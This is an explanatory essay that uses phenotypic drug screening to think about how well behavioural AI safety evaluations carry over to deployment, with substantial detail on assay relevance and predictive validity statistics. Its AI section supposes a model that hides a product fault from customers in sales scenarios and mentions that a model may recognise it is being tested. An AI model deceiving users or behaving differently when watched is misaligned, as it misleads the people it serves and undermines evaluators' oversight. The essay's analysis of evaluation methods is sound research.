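# Assay relevance in phenotypic drug screening and in AI safety evaluation

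## What is a phenotypic screen, and what is its counterpart in AI safety?

A phenotypic screen is a search for compounds that change an observable trait, or phenotype, of a cell, tissue or animal, without first choosing a molecular target. The phenotype might be whether a bacterium grows, how often a mouse has seizures or how much cholesterol is in an animal's blood. Researchers can run the screen without a theory of how a useful compound will work, as long as they have a model of the disease, compounds to test and a way to detect improvement. Whether the improvement will recur in patients depends on how closely the model behaves like the disease, and much drug research has gone into judging that.

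Much AI safety work uses a similar method. Developers change a model, score its behaviour in a set of test situations and keep the changes that improve the score, often without knowing why the behaviour arose or why it changed. Drug discovery is a useful comparison because clinical trials eventually show whether a drug that did well in earlier tests works in patients.

### From compound library to patient

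A typical programme starts with a compound library, a stored collection of molecules. Researchers run the library through an assay, a test procedure that combines a biological system (a purified protein, a dish of cells or a live animal) with a readout, which is what they measure and score. Often the assay also includes a stimulus that makes the system look diseased. The compounds that score well are called hits. In a textbook account, Dunlap and Huryn define a hit as a small molecule of confirmed structure and purity that shows activity at a set threshold in a particular biological test. This definition doesn't require any evidence that the compound works in patients.

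Most hits are too weak or otherwise unsuitable to give to people. Chemists therefore make and test successive variants, looking for a molecule that works at a lower dose, dissolves, lasts long enough in the body and doesn't affect other tissues. This optimisation turns a hit into a lead and sometimes into a drug candidate. Animal tests for toxicity and efficacy follow, usually in more than one species. Clinical trials come last. In phase I, a small number of people, generally healthy volunteers, receive rising doses, mainly to check safety. Phase II tests the drug in small groups of patients, and phase III in larger ones. The outcome that ultimately matters, called the endpoint, is what happens to patients.

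Everything before the endpoint is an expensive stand-in for it. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) puts the path from idea to launch at 12 to 15 years and more than $1 billion. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 13 years and up to $6 billion, and estimates that roughly three quarters of research spending goes on candidates that fail. In the published failure rates it collects, which go back to 1963, between about 80% and 91% of drugs that entered phase I never reached the market, with the highest rates in the 2000s and 2010s. It attributes 77% of the failures to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect, which preclinical tests are meant to check.

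Filipova and colleagues have a stake in that finding. Several of them belong to organisations that campaign against animal experiments, and one works for Emulate, a company that makes organ-on-a-chip devices. But their method for calculating the 77% looks, if anything, cautious, since they counted every undisclosed reason for failure as non-biological. Interpreting the figure is harder, because a high failure rate could mean that the tests are poor, or that good drugs are so rare that even a decent test passes mostly bad ones. Either way, the failed candidates had looked good enough in the laboratory for somebody to pay for a trial.

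### Two ways to look for a drug

The alternative to a phenotypic screen is target-based discovery. Researchers choose one molecule, usually a protein, that they believe drives the disease, and search for compounds that act on it. The assay often needs only the purified protein and a way to detect whether a compound affects it, so a laboratory can test a large library quickly. Phenotypic assays use whole cells or organisms and run more slowly, according to the comparison in *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*.

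Phenotypic screening is the older practice. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans*, a review of drug screens in worms, describes the classic case, in which Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues synthesised 900 compounds and tested them one after another in rabbits with syphilis. Compound 606 worked, and it came into general use in 1910 under the name Salvarsan. The discoverers of the great antibiotics of the mid-twentieth century worked in much the same way, putting a substance on bacteria and recording whether they grew. Other researchers often worked out the mechanism (the chain of causes behind the effect) only years after the drug was approved.

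In the 1980s molecular biology made it practical to work on one chosen protein, or target, at a time, and the sequencing of the human genome in 2001 strengthened the case for doing so. The industry moved to this approach, which was appealing because a target gives a programme a hypothesis and chemists can design molecules to fit the target.

But a target-based programme succeeds only if the target matters in the human disease, the compound's particular action on the target can produce the desired response, and activity in preclinical tests carries over to patients. A phenotypic screen doesn't require the first two assumptions, because the researcher observes the compound's overall effect on a cell or animal, however many molecules it acts on. It still assumes that results carry over to patients, and this assumption matters more than in a target-based programme, since a researcher who doesn't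 know the mechanism has little other evidence to show that an assay is misleading.

Dropping the first two assumptions can lead to valuable drugs. *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) describes lenalidomide, a blood-cancer drug with sales above $12 billion in 2020. Its developers started from thalidomide, which doctors and researchers had already seen affect inflammation, blood-vessel growth and a bone-marrow cancer. Researchers learned only several years after lenalidomide's approval that it binds a protein called cereblon and so redirects the cell's disposal machinery to proteins it would otherwise leave alone. Nobody knew during development that a drug could act through cereblon, so developers starting from known targets would have had little reason to try it.

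### The return of phenotypic screening, and the argument over the count

By about 2010, the industry had focused on targets for a quarter of a century, and the cost of each new drug was still rising. Then a count of how drugs had been discovered improved the reputation of phenotypic screening. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, reviewed the 259 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1999 and 2008 and identified 75 as first-in-class, meaning that they worked by a new molecular mechanism. Of these, 25 were biologics, such as antibodies and other proteins, and 50 were small molecules, the chemical compounds found in most pills. Phenotypic screening accounted for 28 of the small molecules and target-based screening for 17.

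That was surprising, given where the money had gone. For "follower" drugs, which use a mechanism that an earlier drug had established, the order reversed, with 83 coming from target-based screening and 30 from phenotypic screening. This makes sense because the earlier drug had already shown that the target matters in patients. Among drugs with new mechanisms, phenotypic screening led by seven to one in disorders of the central nervous system and by seven to three in infectious disease, but trailed by three to five in cancer.

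Vincent and colleagues date the revival of phenotypic screening to this result, which they describe as a majority of first-in-class drugs. That slightly overstates it, because 28 is a majority of the 50 small molecules but only 37% of all 75 drugs.

In 2014 three scientists at the drug company Novartis repeated the count over a longer period, with stricter definitions, and got a quite different result. Of the 113 first-in-class drugs they found among the FDA's approvals from 1999 to 2013, they traced 78 to target-based work (45 small molecules and 33 biologics) and 33 to work that had begun without a target. They put the other two in neither group. They accepted only eight of the drugs that had begun without a target as products of phenotypic screening.

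Part of the gap comes from the biologics. They were a separate category in the first count, but the Novartis team classed them as target-based, because an antibody against a chosen protein depends on a target hypothesis as much as a pill does. Another part comes from the five extra years, which added many target-based drugs. These two changes are enough to reverse the order. Even among small molecules alone, with every drug found without a target counted as phenotypic, the longer period has 45 target-based drugs and 32 phenotypic ones.

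The count falls from 33 to eight because the Novartis team defined "phenotypic" more narrowly than Swinney and Anthony had. The team reserved "phenotypic screening" for tests of a large number of compounds, in most cases chosen at random, in an assay that makes no assumption about the target. They called the other 25 drugs chemocentric because each began with a particular compound whose effects were already known. Nitisinone, for instance, treats a rare inherited disorder of tyrosine metabolism. It comes from a family of weedkillers, and toxicologists noticed its effect on tyrosine during safety testing. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, descends from a natural product whose nicotine-like activity chemists had known since 1912. Both drugs are listed as phenotypic in the first count, although neither came from anything a laboratory today would call a screen.

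Use of the term "phenotypic" still varies. *Timelines of translational science*, a later study of drugs approved between 2010 and 2014, returned to the broad rule and classed a drug as phenotypic if its discoverers found the lead compound through its activity in animals or cell culture.

The broad definition is the right one for asking whether people can find good drugs without knowing the target. They can, since the mechanism was still unclear or unknown for nine of the 33 drugs in the recount. For a company deciding whether to put a large library through a cell assay, the narrow definition is the relevant one, and eight drugs in fifteen years is weak evidence for doing so. Seven of the eight fight infections or stop cells from multiplying, effects that researchers can observe fairly directly in a dish of cells. Vincent and colleagues, who favour phenotypic screening, concede that many of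 its historical successes came from live animals, from patients or from luck. Unexpected effects in patients led to new uses for sildenafil and minoxidil, but when they wrote, planned screens of existing clinical compounds had yielded no approved new use.

Timing makes both counts harder to interpret. Swinney and Anthony considered whether target-based methods were too new to have shown their full results, but saw no strong sign of such a lag in the cumulative approvals. The recount gives more reason to think there was a lag. Drugs found without a target took a median of 25 years from the first publication to approval, and all but four of them originated before 1985, when the tools for target-based work barely existed. Still, the year-by-year figures showed no statistically significant trend towards either approach.

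Neither count includes the failures, which seems the more serious gap. Without knowing how many programmes of each sort companies started, we can't calculate success rates from the 28 and 17 approvals. The industry favoured target-based programmes in those years, so including the failures would probably help the case for phenotypic screening.

Companies and universities had spent about twenty years running reporter gene assays, in which engineered cells give off a measurable signal, such as light, when a chosen gene switches on. These are rather artificial phenotypic screens. In its recount, the Novartis team could not find a single first-in-class drug that had come from one, so using living cells and leaving the target open was evidently not enough to produce such drugs.

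### The counterpart in AI safety

A language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, an automatic procedure runs through enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Fine-tuning trains the model further on narrower material, for example by showing it sample answers of the kind the developer wants or by rewarding answers that a grader rates highly. Nobody writes rules for the model's behaviour the way a programmer writes an ordinary program, so reading the code does not show developers how the model will act, and they have to find out in some other way.

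The most common way to test a model for safety is a behavioural evaluation, which scores what the model says or does in set situations without examining its internals. The grader may be a person, a simple script or another language model. Interpretability is the attempt to find out which computations inside the model produce which behaviour.

Mechanism-free safety work means changing a model until its measured behaviour improves, without explaining why the behaviour arose or changed. Suppose a developer wants a model that deceives people less. She writes 1,000 scenarios in which the model plays a sales assistant who is told to close the deal and whose notes show that the product has a fault. A grader finds that the model hides the fault in 120 of them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of frank answers and runs 1,000 new scenarios of the same design. This time the grader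 finds that the model hides the fault in 20. The measured rate of deception has dropped from 12% to 2%.

That is a real result, and she got it without knowing what had produced the deception. She also does not know whether the fine-tuning made the model more truthful in general or only where a salesman is talking about a faulty product. Users will ask the model for legal letters, medical explanations and working software, and her 1,000 scenarios contain none of these.

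The parts of her procedure line up with those of a phenotypic screen:

| Phenotypic screen | Mechanism-free safety work |
|---|---|
| Compound | Intervention, such as a round of fine-tuning |
| Disease model (cells, tissue or an animal) | Test scenario |
| Readout | Grader and the score it assigns |
| Outcome in patients | Behaviour in deployment, when people use the model |

A chemist optimises a hit by making variants and keeping the ones that score best. The developer does roughly the same when she adjusts her training examples and runs the scenarios again. Target-based discovery would correspond to work that starts from interpretability, where researchers find the internal computation responsible for the deception and then change it.

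The analogy is inexact, because counting dead bacteria takes less judgement than deciding whether an answer was deceptive, and because a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which a compound cannot do. But the inference has the same form in both fields. A biologist sees diseased cells recover in a dish and expects patients to recover. A developer sees a deception rate of 2% in a test and expects the model to seldom deceive its users. Each is drawing a conclusion about something other than the system tested, and needs a reason to think the result will carry over. Drug researchers have tried to say what such a reason would look like, in design rules such as the rule of 3 and in the idea of a chain of translatability that runs from the disease model to the patient. AI developers face the same problem.

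## What makes an assay relevant to a disease?

Most screens produce hits whether or not the assay resembles the disease, so a long list of hits doesn't show that the assay is good. Researchers need a way to judge the assay before they spend years on the hits. Fabien Vincent of Pfizer and his co-authors proposed the phenotypic screening "rule of 3" in *Developing predictive assays*, published in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2015. The rule is that three parts of an assay should be relevant to the disease. The system (the cells, tissue or animal) should have a clear link to the disease. The stimulus should be physiological, meaning something that happens in the body, and an assay that needs no stimulus is better still. The readout should be close to the clinical endpoint.

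Laboratories often use less relevant assays, mainly because the more relevant ones are slower, more expensive and harder to run on a large compound library.

### A system with a clear link to the disease

The parasites that cause leishmaniasis take one form in the insect that carries them and another in the human body. *Screening out irrelevant cell-based models of disease* (Horvath, Aulner and colleagues, 2016) reports that assays on the insect form yielded no viable lead compounds. Those assays used the right organism, alive and whole, but at a stage that doesn't occur in patients. Other researchers let the parasites multiply inside macrophages, the immune cells they infect in people. That assay took much longer and could handle fewer compounds, but it produced leads.

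Cell assays for other diseases have similar problems. Most have used immortalised cell lines, which divide indefinitely. Laboratories have grown these lines for so many generations that their genes have drifted far from those of the original tissue. Standard incubators hold about 20% oxygen, but levels in the body range from about 1% in parts of the skin to 14% in arterial blood. The plastic or glass under the cells is far stiffer than any tissue except bone and cartilage. This matters a lot for liver cells, because a liver becomes stiff only when it is scarred. According to Horvath and colleagues, toxicologists who mean to test a drug on healthy liver therefore typically test it under the conditions of a diseased one.

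Assays also leave out cell types. Most liver toxicity assays contain only hepatocytes, which make up about 60% of the liver's cells, but some compounds cause damage partly through the other cell types. In pancreatic cancer, dense tissue around the tumour keeps drugs out. Researchers can reproduce this by growing cancer cells with fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue. Horvath and colleagues credit such cultures with predicting the poor response of solid tumours to dasatinib, which must get through that tissue to act on the cancer.

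### A stimulus that hits can't simply block

Healthy cells in a dish don't look diseased, and many diseases take decades to develop, so researchers often make the cells sick quickly with a stimulus such as a toxin or a large dose of an inflammatory protein. The rule advises against this because a crude stimulus selects compounds that block the stimulus without affecting the disease.

A Parkinson's screen that Horvath and colleagues cite shows how this could happen. It used a good system, dopamine-producing neurons grown from human stem cells, which are close to the cells that die in the disease. The researchers poisoned the neurons with MPP+ and rotenone and looked for compounds that protected them. MPP+ enters these neurons through a protein that normally carries dopamine back into the cell. A compound that blocked this protein would keep MPP+ out, and the neurons would survive. The compound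 would look like an excellent hit, but it would not help a patient whose neurons are dying for some other reason.

Using two poisons helps, since a compound that only kept MPP+ out of neurons would fail against rotenone. But both poisons disrupt the same step in the cell's energy supply, so a compound that protected neurons against both might still treat only that injury, not the disease.

An assay without a stimulus avoids this if the cells are already diseased. Researchers can now take skin or other cells from a patient, turn them into stem cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, and grow those into a different tissue. Neurons made this way from a patient with Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder of brain development, have smaller cell bodies than healthy neurons and fewer of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals, even without a stimulus. A screen on these neurons identified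 two molecules that corrected faults in the connections between them.

Patient cells work best as a model when a single faulty gene causes the disease, and Horvath and colleagues note that stem-cell models have mostly covered rare disorders of that kind. Common diseases usually involve many genes and the patient's environment. Diseases of old age are even harder to model because the cells resemble embryonic ones. Some researchers have used stressors to make the cells in Parkinson's models look older, but patient cells were supposed to make such a stimulus unnecessary.

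### A readout close to the endpoint

A heart-safety test is meant to predict whether a drug will disturb a patient's heartbeat. Researchers have traditionally used cells engineered to carry only one kind of ion channel, a pore through which electrical signals pass. The heartbeat depends on several kinds of channel working together, and Horvath and colleagues call these single-channel assays poor predictors of dangerous rhythms. Heart muscle cells grown from stem cells beat in the dish, so researchers can record something much closer to a patient's heartbeat, although the cells are still too immature to contract quite as adult heart muscle does.

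According to Technology Networks' *Advances in Phenotypic Screening*, the hallmarks of a disease do not always correspond to anything a laboratory can easily screen for, so researchers use an underlying molecular event as a surrogate. The assay's relevance then depends on whether they have understood that event correctly. In several diseases of the nervous system, for example, clumps of protein build up in the brain, and an assay can easily measure whether a compound reduces them. But researchers disagree about whether the clumps cause irreversible damage or are part of the cell's defence. If they are a defence, the compounds that score best in the assay would be the ones that disable that defence.

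Horvath and colleagues describe a similar doubt in type 1 diabetes. A screen could measure whether cells make and release more insulin, or whether they break down old stores of it so that fresh insulin can get out, and it is unclear which would help a patient more. They advise choosing readouts that correspond to clinical symptoms or to biomarkers of the disease's outcome. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease or of a drug's effect, such as the level of a protein in the blood. The advice is sound, but it depends on clinicians already knowing which biomarkers track the outcome.

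The rule of 3 is practitioners' advice and has no scale or pass mark, so it wouldn't settle a disagreement between two teams about whether a cell line has a "clear link" to a disease. It is more useful for finding the weakest part of an assay. For example, the Parkinson's screen would do well on its system but badly on its stimulus, which a team would miss if it looked only at the use of human neurons.

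### What Horvath and colleagues add

Horvath and colleagues, members of a European network of specialists in cell-based assays, list ten considerations for making an assay relevant to a disease. Most are practical instructions for setting up the assay. Researchers should check the identity of their cells by DNA fingerprinting and use protocols that other laboratories can repeat. The cells should match the patient's age, and their surroundings should match the tissue in oxygen, nutrients, stiffness and mechanical forces. If several organs affect the outcome, the assay should include more than one tissue. Cells should come from many patients, because one donor's cells may respond differently from everyone else's. Horvath and colleagues also want laboratories to keep a checklist of which features of human physiology an assay reproduces and which it leaves out.

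One of the two considerations that go beyond the rule of 3 is dose. Researchers can expose cells to a compound at any concentration for any length of time, but a patient's body absorbs, breaks down and excretes it. If a compound works in the dish only at a concentration no patient could reach, the result isn't useful, however relevant the cells are. Horvath and colleagues therefore recommend dosing the assay to imitate the levels expected in the body.

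The other is a direct comparison of how patients respond to a drug with how their own cells respond to it. Vincent and colleagues describe encouraging results from organoids, small three-dimensional cultures grown from pieces of a patient's tumour. Organoids from gastrointestinal and pancreatic cancers varied widely in their response to standard chemotherapy, and their responses closely matched those of the patients they came from. This is stronger evidence than any resemblance under the microscope, because it tests whether the cells' response can be used to infer the patient's, which is the purpose of the assay. The comparison requires patients who have already received the drug, so it can't directly show how the assay will perform on a drug with a new mechanism.

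The list is long, and following it would make any assay slower and more expensive. Horvath and colleagues accept this but argue that the benefit justifies the extra time and expense. They have a stake in this conclusion, since many of them run screening laboratories and the article ends by asking for more money for assay development. They also concede that most of the new cell technologies they recommend are too new for anyone to say how well they predict results in patients.

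### The chain of translatability

Moffat, Vincent and three other drug industry scientists proposed a more demanding requirement in *Opportunities and challenges in phenotypic drug discovery* (*Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, 2017). They argued that a phenotypic programme needs a chain of translatability, meaning a mechanism shared by the disease model, the assay readout and the disease in humans.

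An assay can look good on each part of the rule of 3 and still not reproduce the cause of the disease. Suppose a team grows neurons from patients with a degenerative disease, adds no stimulus and counts how many survive. The cells come from patients, and neuron death is close to what harms those patients. But the neurons in the dish may be dying for a different reason, such as the lack of the support cells that feed them in the brain. The team would then be screening for compounds that help neurons cope with a poor culture.

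The 2017 article sets out three steps for building a chain:

1. Find a molecular signature of the disease in patients. This might be a set of genes that are more active, or less active, in diseased tissue than in healthy tissue.
2. Build a cell model and measure its signature. If the signature doesn't match the one from patients, reject the model.
3. Run the screen, investigate how the hits work, and discard those whose mechanism does not touch the pathways involved in the disease.

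This approach starts with patients, which exposes a bad model before anyone spends money on screening with it. Laboratories tend to start instead from the cells they have and ask afterwards whether the results apply to patients.

Moffat and his co-authors describe a disease and its cell model as overlapping causal networks. In the patient, many causes act on one another and eventually produce symptoms. The cell model has its own network, which ends in the readout. The two networks share some causes, but each also has causes that the other lacks. A compound can improve the readout by acting on any cause in the model that leads to it, but it may help the patient only if that cause is shared. A compound that acts on a cause found only in patients will do nothing in the assay, so the team will discard it without learning that it might have helped.

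The picture also explains the stimulus rule. Adding a poison introduces a cause into the model's network that patients don't have and that leads straight to the readout, so compounds have an easy way to score well. Matching the signatures in the second step is a way to find a model with a large overlap, and the third step removes hits that fall outside that overlap.

The chain can also hold when the assay looks artificial. For example, a screen that did not follow the rule of 3 led to a working drug for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease.

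### Checking the links

In their 2022 review, Vincent and colleagues keep the chain as the central requirement but are stricter about what counts as evidence for it. They argue that relevant cells and culture conditions are necessary but do not guarantee relevance to the disease. Researchers should compare a model with patients on features such as tissue appearance, molecular profile and drug response.

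The review's example is a model of a severe form of fatty liver disease, in which researchers grow three types of human liver cell together in three dimensions. The culture resembles diseased liver under the microscope, has a similar pattern of gene activity and releases similar biomarkers. It also responds to obeticholic acid, a compound that improves the appearance of patients' liver tissue. Four points of agreement are much better than one, but the drug response is the weakest of them. The FDA had not approved obeticholic acid for this disease when the review appeared, and a response to a compound of uncertain value can't show much about whether the model identifies valuable compounds.

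The third step, discarding hits whose mechanisms are irrelevant, requires knowing something about each hit's mechanism, which a phenotypic screen doesn't reveal. Identifying the exact target can take years. Vincent and colleagues recommend a quicker method: recording the broad changes a hit causes in cells (which genes become more active, how the cells change shape) and comparing the pattern with a library of patterns from well-understood drugs. One team used this method to match the compound tapinarof to drugs that activate a particular receptor, and later experiments confirmed the match.

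But a hit with a wholly new mechanism may match nothing in the library, and new mechanisms are the main reason for running a phenotypic screen. The review acknowledges this and expects the libraries to improve with time. Meanwhile, a team that discards every hit it can't connect to a known disease pathway will probably lose some of its most original compounds, while keeping them all gives up much of the protection the third step was meant to provide.

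### Knowing the disease without knowing the target

Phenotypic screening is attractive because it needs no theory of how a drug will work, but choosing a relevant system, stimulus and readout takes a great deal of knowledge about the disease. Vincent and colleagues call this a conundrum, because phenotypic screening is most valuable for diseases without a well-established target, and these tend to be the diseases that researchers understand least.

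An assay can be relevant to a disease even when the drug target is unknown. People infected with hepatitis B carry large numbers of non-infectious particles bearing a viral protein called the S antigen, which makes the immune system tolerate the virus. The antigen's level also helps predict how the illness will progress. A team could therefore screen for compounds that reduce the release of the antigen from infected cells without knowing which molecule such a compound would have to bind. The antiviral RG7834 has this effect, and it entered phase I trials before anyone had identified its target. Reaching phase I doesn't establish that a drug helps patients, but the example shows that "target-agnostic" ought to mean leaving the target open while knowing quite precisely what the drug should change.

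Vincent and colleagues report that specific knowledge of mechanisms now guides many phenotypic screens, an approach they call "mechanism-informed" and credit to Moffat. Phenotypic and target-based work are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

For some diseases, the knowledge needed to design a relevant assay doesn't exist. Moffat and his co-authors admit that oncology and neuroscience, two of the fields where patients most need new drugs, often lack a chain of translatability. Horvath and colleagues explain that standard cell lines capture little of the variety of cancer cells in a tumour or the signals it exchanges with the healthy tissue around it. They add that researchers studying neurodegeneration lack robust models and have a limited understanding of which targets could prevent or repair the damage.

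This admission seems to conflict with Swinney and Anthony's count, in which phenotypic screening had a strong lead in disorders of the central nervous system. Lacosamide, an epilepsy drug approved in 2008, suggests how a field without a chain could do so well. It came from work on an animal model of epilepsy, and researchers were still investigating its mechanism in 2022. An animal's seizure is so much like a patient's that a drug that stopped one had a fair chance of stopping the other, so nobody had to trace the causes. Dementia and schizophrenia have no sign that is as easy to observe in a mouse.

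So a chain can exist without anyone being able to describe it. If a model shares a mechanism with the disease, the assay will work equally well whether researchers chose it by luck or from knowledge of the disease. But they need that knowledge to tell beforehand which assays are relevant. A team without it may still succeed, but it has little basis for confidence until the clinical trial.

### Attempts to manage with less knowledge

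One response to this problem is to measure so much that nobody has to decide in advance what matters. Researchers record the activity of thousands of genes in diseased and healthy cells, treat the whole difference as the disease phenotype, and screen for compounds that push diseased cells back towards the healthy pattern. The readout then comes from data on the disease, so researchers don't need a theory of the disease to choose it.

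Vincent and colleagues review mixed results. One group used this method to find a compound that reversed pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease of the blood vessels of the lung, in animals. The group used gene patterns from cancer cells but thought that patterns from blood-vessel cells would work better. Another group, studying a rare family of gut and pancreatic tumours, used gene activity to identify proteins that seemed to keep the tumour cells in their diseased state. It then tested whether 107 compounds could reverse that activity. Its attempts to validate two of the drugs that this method had picked out for individual patients were inconclusive. Vincent and colleagues describe the promise of such methods as still in its infancy.

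A gene signature raises the same uncertainty as protein clumps. Some of the differences it records between sick and healthy cells will be causes of the disease, some will be consequences, and some will be the cell's attempts to defend itself, so a compound that reversed the whole signature would also reverse the defences.

An assay's timing also affects which proteins' effects it reveals, according to Vincent and Gianni (*Cell Chemical Biology*, 2025), as cited in lecture slides from the University of Toronto. A team that photographs its cells too soon after treatment could miss a slow-acting compound, even if it chose the system, stimulus and readout well.

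Other developments move away from the rule of 3. Drug Discovery News' *Phenotypic drug discovery with AI* describes screens in which biologists apply a large library of compounds to undisturbed cells, photograph the cells and use a machine-learning program to flag the compounds that change their appearance. A single screen can pick up signals relevant to many diseases. It needs no stimulus, so in one sense it satisfies the strictest version of the stimulus rule. But if the cells are healthy, a compound has no disease to correct, and a flag shows only that the compound changes how the cells look. Researchers still have to establish every link between that change and a patient's disease.

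Vincent and colleagues treat agreement between laboratory and clinical results as the decisive evidence, and would not call a disease model translational without it. They recognise that a project gets this evidence only long after it has had to choose its assay. Results from earlier projects could help with that choice, but Horvath and colleagues knew of no systematic record of how accurately established assays had predicted clinical outcomes. They proposed that laboratories routinely measure, for every assay in use, how often its positive and negative results prove correct.

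## How much does a small loss of predictive validity cost?

A test's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its positive results that prove correct. In drug development a low PPV is expensive because each stage costs more per candidate than the one before. A laboratory can raise PPV by testing more candidates and keeping only the very best, or by using a test with higher predictive validity, which is the correlation across candidates between the test's score and the real outcome in patients. At a correlation of 1 the score ranks the candidates perfectly, and at 0 it carries no information about them.

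Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a statistical model to compare the two ways of raising PPV. They found that when good candidates are rare, a loss of 0.1 in the correlation can cancel out a tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold, increase in the number of candidates tested.

They distinguish predictive validity from reliability, which is whether repeat measurements agree. A laboratory can make a test more reliable by repeating it, but that won't make the test better at predicting how patients respond. If the developer in the earlier example ran 10,000 sales scenarios instead of 1,000, she would get a more precise estimate of the rate of deception, but still only for sales talk.

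### The model

Each candidate has a test score, Y, and a true outcome, R, such as its benefit to patients. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the model, Y and R are jointly normal with correlation ρ. On a graph of R against Y, the candidates form an oval cloud that narrows towards a straight line as ρ approaches 1.

A candidate passes the test if Y is at least some threshold a, and it is truly good if R is at least some threshold b. Then:

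PPV = P(Y ≥ a and R ≥ b) / P(Y ≥ a)

The top line is the share of all candidates that pass and are good. The bottom line is the share that pass.

The threshold a also represents the amount of screening. If only the top 1 in 1,000 candidates passes, the laboratory has to test about 1,000 for each pass, so a larger library allows a stricter threshold. The threshold b represents how hard the problem is. It rises when patients already have a good, cheap drug, because a new one has to be better, and the same test then has a lower PPV.

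Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, published tables of the same quantity for employers, with job applicants as the candidates and satisfactory work as the outcome. Scannell and Bosley later applied the same mathematics to drug research as a whole.

### A worked example

Under the normal assumption, the true outcomes of candidates with a given score y are normally distributed with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². This lets us calculate by hand how much a high score is worth.

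Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, which puts b at 3.09. One laboratory tests 200 compounds using a test with a ρ of 0.8. The highest of 200 scores is typically about 2.75. A compound with that score has an expected true outcome of 0.8 × 2.75 = 2.20, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. For the compound to be good, its true outcome must exceed the expected value by at least (3.09 − 2.20)/0.6, or about 1.5, standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 7%.

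A second laboratory screens 10 million compounds with a test whose ρ is 0.2. Its highest score is about 5.3, much higher than the first laboratory's, but the compound's expected true outcome is only 0.2 × 5.3 = 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.98. To succeed, the compound has to beat that expected value by about 2.07 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2%.

So the first laboratory's best compound is more than three times as likely to be good as the second's, although the second laboratory tested 50,000 times as many compounds. For simplicity, this calculation uses one typical top score. Averaging over all the top scores a batch might produce raises the first laboratory's probability to about 9% and leaves the second's at 2%.

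*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, uses the comparison to explain why a screen of a few hundred dyes in the 1930s produced an antibacterial drug when far larger screens decades later did not. The correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 are illustrative, since nobody measured them for either kind of screen.

Repeating the calculation with the tests and the libraries swapped gives the chance that the top-scoring compound is good in all four cases:

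| Predictive validity | Best of 200 | Best of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.5% | 2% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 7% | 97% |

Screening 50,000 times as much makes success only four times as likely with the poor test, but almost certain with the good one. Scannell and Bosley therefore advise laboratories to improve a test before spending money on running it faster, and to speed up a good test only if the change doesn't noticeably reduce its validity.

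### The price of 0.1

For a more ordinary case, Scannell and colleagues again assume that 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, and set the throughput at 10,000, so only the top 1 in 10,000 passes. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 then raises PPV from 5% to 10%. With ρ still at 0.4, a laboratory would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

Suppose a laboratory replaces a slow assay on patients' cells with a fast one on a standard cell line, and ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. By the same figures, the laboratory would need to screen forty times as many compounds to offset the loss. If the new assay handles only ten times as many, the candidates it selects are less likely to work than before.

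The amount of extra screening needed to offset a given loss of validity varies. In Oxford University's *Better engine, worse compass*, a news article about the 2016 paper, Scannell illustrates the idea with a test that finds one useful drug per 100 compounds at a correlation of 0.9, one per 1,000 at 0.8 and one per 10,000 at 0.7. In the model, the factor is not always ten, but depends on how rare good candidates are, how strict the threshold is and where ρ starts. When ρ is near zero, extra screening does so little that no practical amount would make up for a loss of 0.1.

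Most scientists would hardly notice a change of this size. Statistics textbooks commonly put correlations from 0.5 to 0.7 in the same "medium" band, and according to Scannell and colleagues, telling 0.5 from 0.7 with confidence would take a sample in the hundreds. The number of compounds tested per week, however, is easy to count and report, and Scannell and Bosley suspect that this is partly why managers favour throughput.

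Scannell and his co-authors also estimate that a predictive validity of 0.7 rather than 0.5 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters trials, treating everything a company does before phase I as one large test. Getting a candidate into trials costs roughly $100 million, including the cost of failures. Unlike the PPV figures, these estimates depend on assumptions about trial costs and future profits. Scannell has a commercial interest in the subject, since his consultancy's clients include firms that sell disease models.

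### Several tests in a row

Drug programmes use many tests. Scannell and Bosley examined whether a series of mediocre tests can match a good one, using a simplified case where 10% of candidates are good and each test passes the top 10%. Every test has the same correlation with the outcome, and any two tests have that same correlation with each other.

| Tests in series | Correlation (ρ) | Candidates screened per good one found |
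|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |

The single good test also has a higher PPV than either series. Taylor and Russell's tables confirm the first row. They show that, for these settings, 69% of the candidates that pass will be good. Since a tenth of all candidates pass, about 6.9 in every 100, or roughly one in 14, both pass and are good.

Weak tests require so much screening because they reject good candidates along with bad ones. With four tests at a correlation of 0.3, the laboratory has to screen about 739 candidates for each good one it finds. About 74 of those 739 are good, so the series rejects 73 good candidates. It raises the share of good candidates from 10% to 48%, but four tests at 0.9 raise it to 91% and require screening only 22 candidates for each good one found. A company that looks only at the candidates it kept won't know how many good ones it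 rejected.

### How a second test can make things worse

Adding a test normally raises PPV. Scannell and Bosley found an exception when the second test agrees closely with the first but hardly at all with the outcome.

Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with the true outcome. The second has a correlation of 0.8 with the first test but only 0.2 with the outcome. Under the model, the best estimate of a candidate's true outcome from its two scores is

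0.94 × (first score) − 0.56 × (second score)

The second score has a minus sign, so among candidates with the same result on the first test, those that did better on the second are less promising. A compound can do well on the first test by helping with the disease or by exploiting a quirk of the assay. In the Parkinson's screen, for example, a compound might exploit a quirk by keeping the poison out of the neurons. If the second test mostly measures the same quirk, a high score on it suggests that the quirk explains the first score too.

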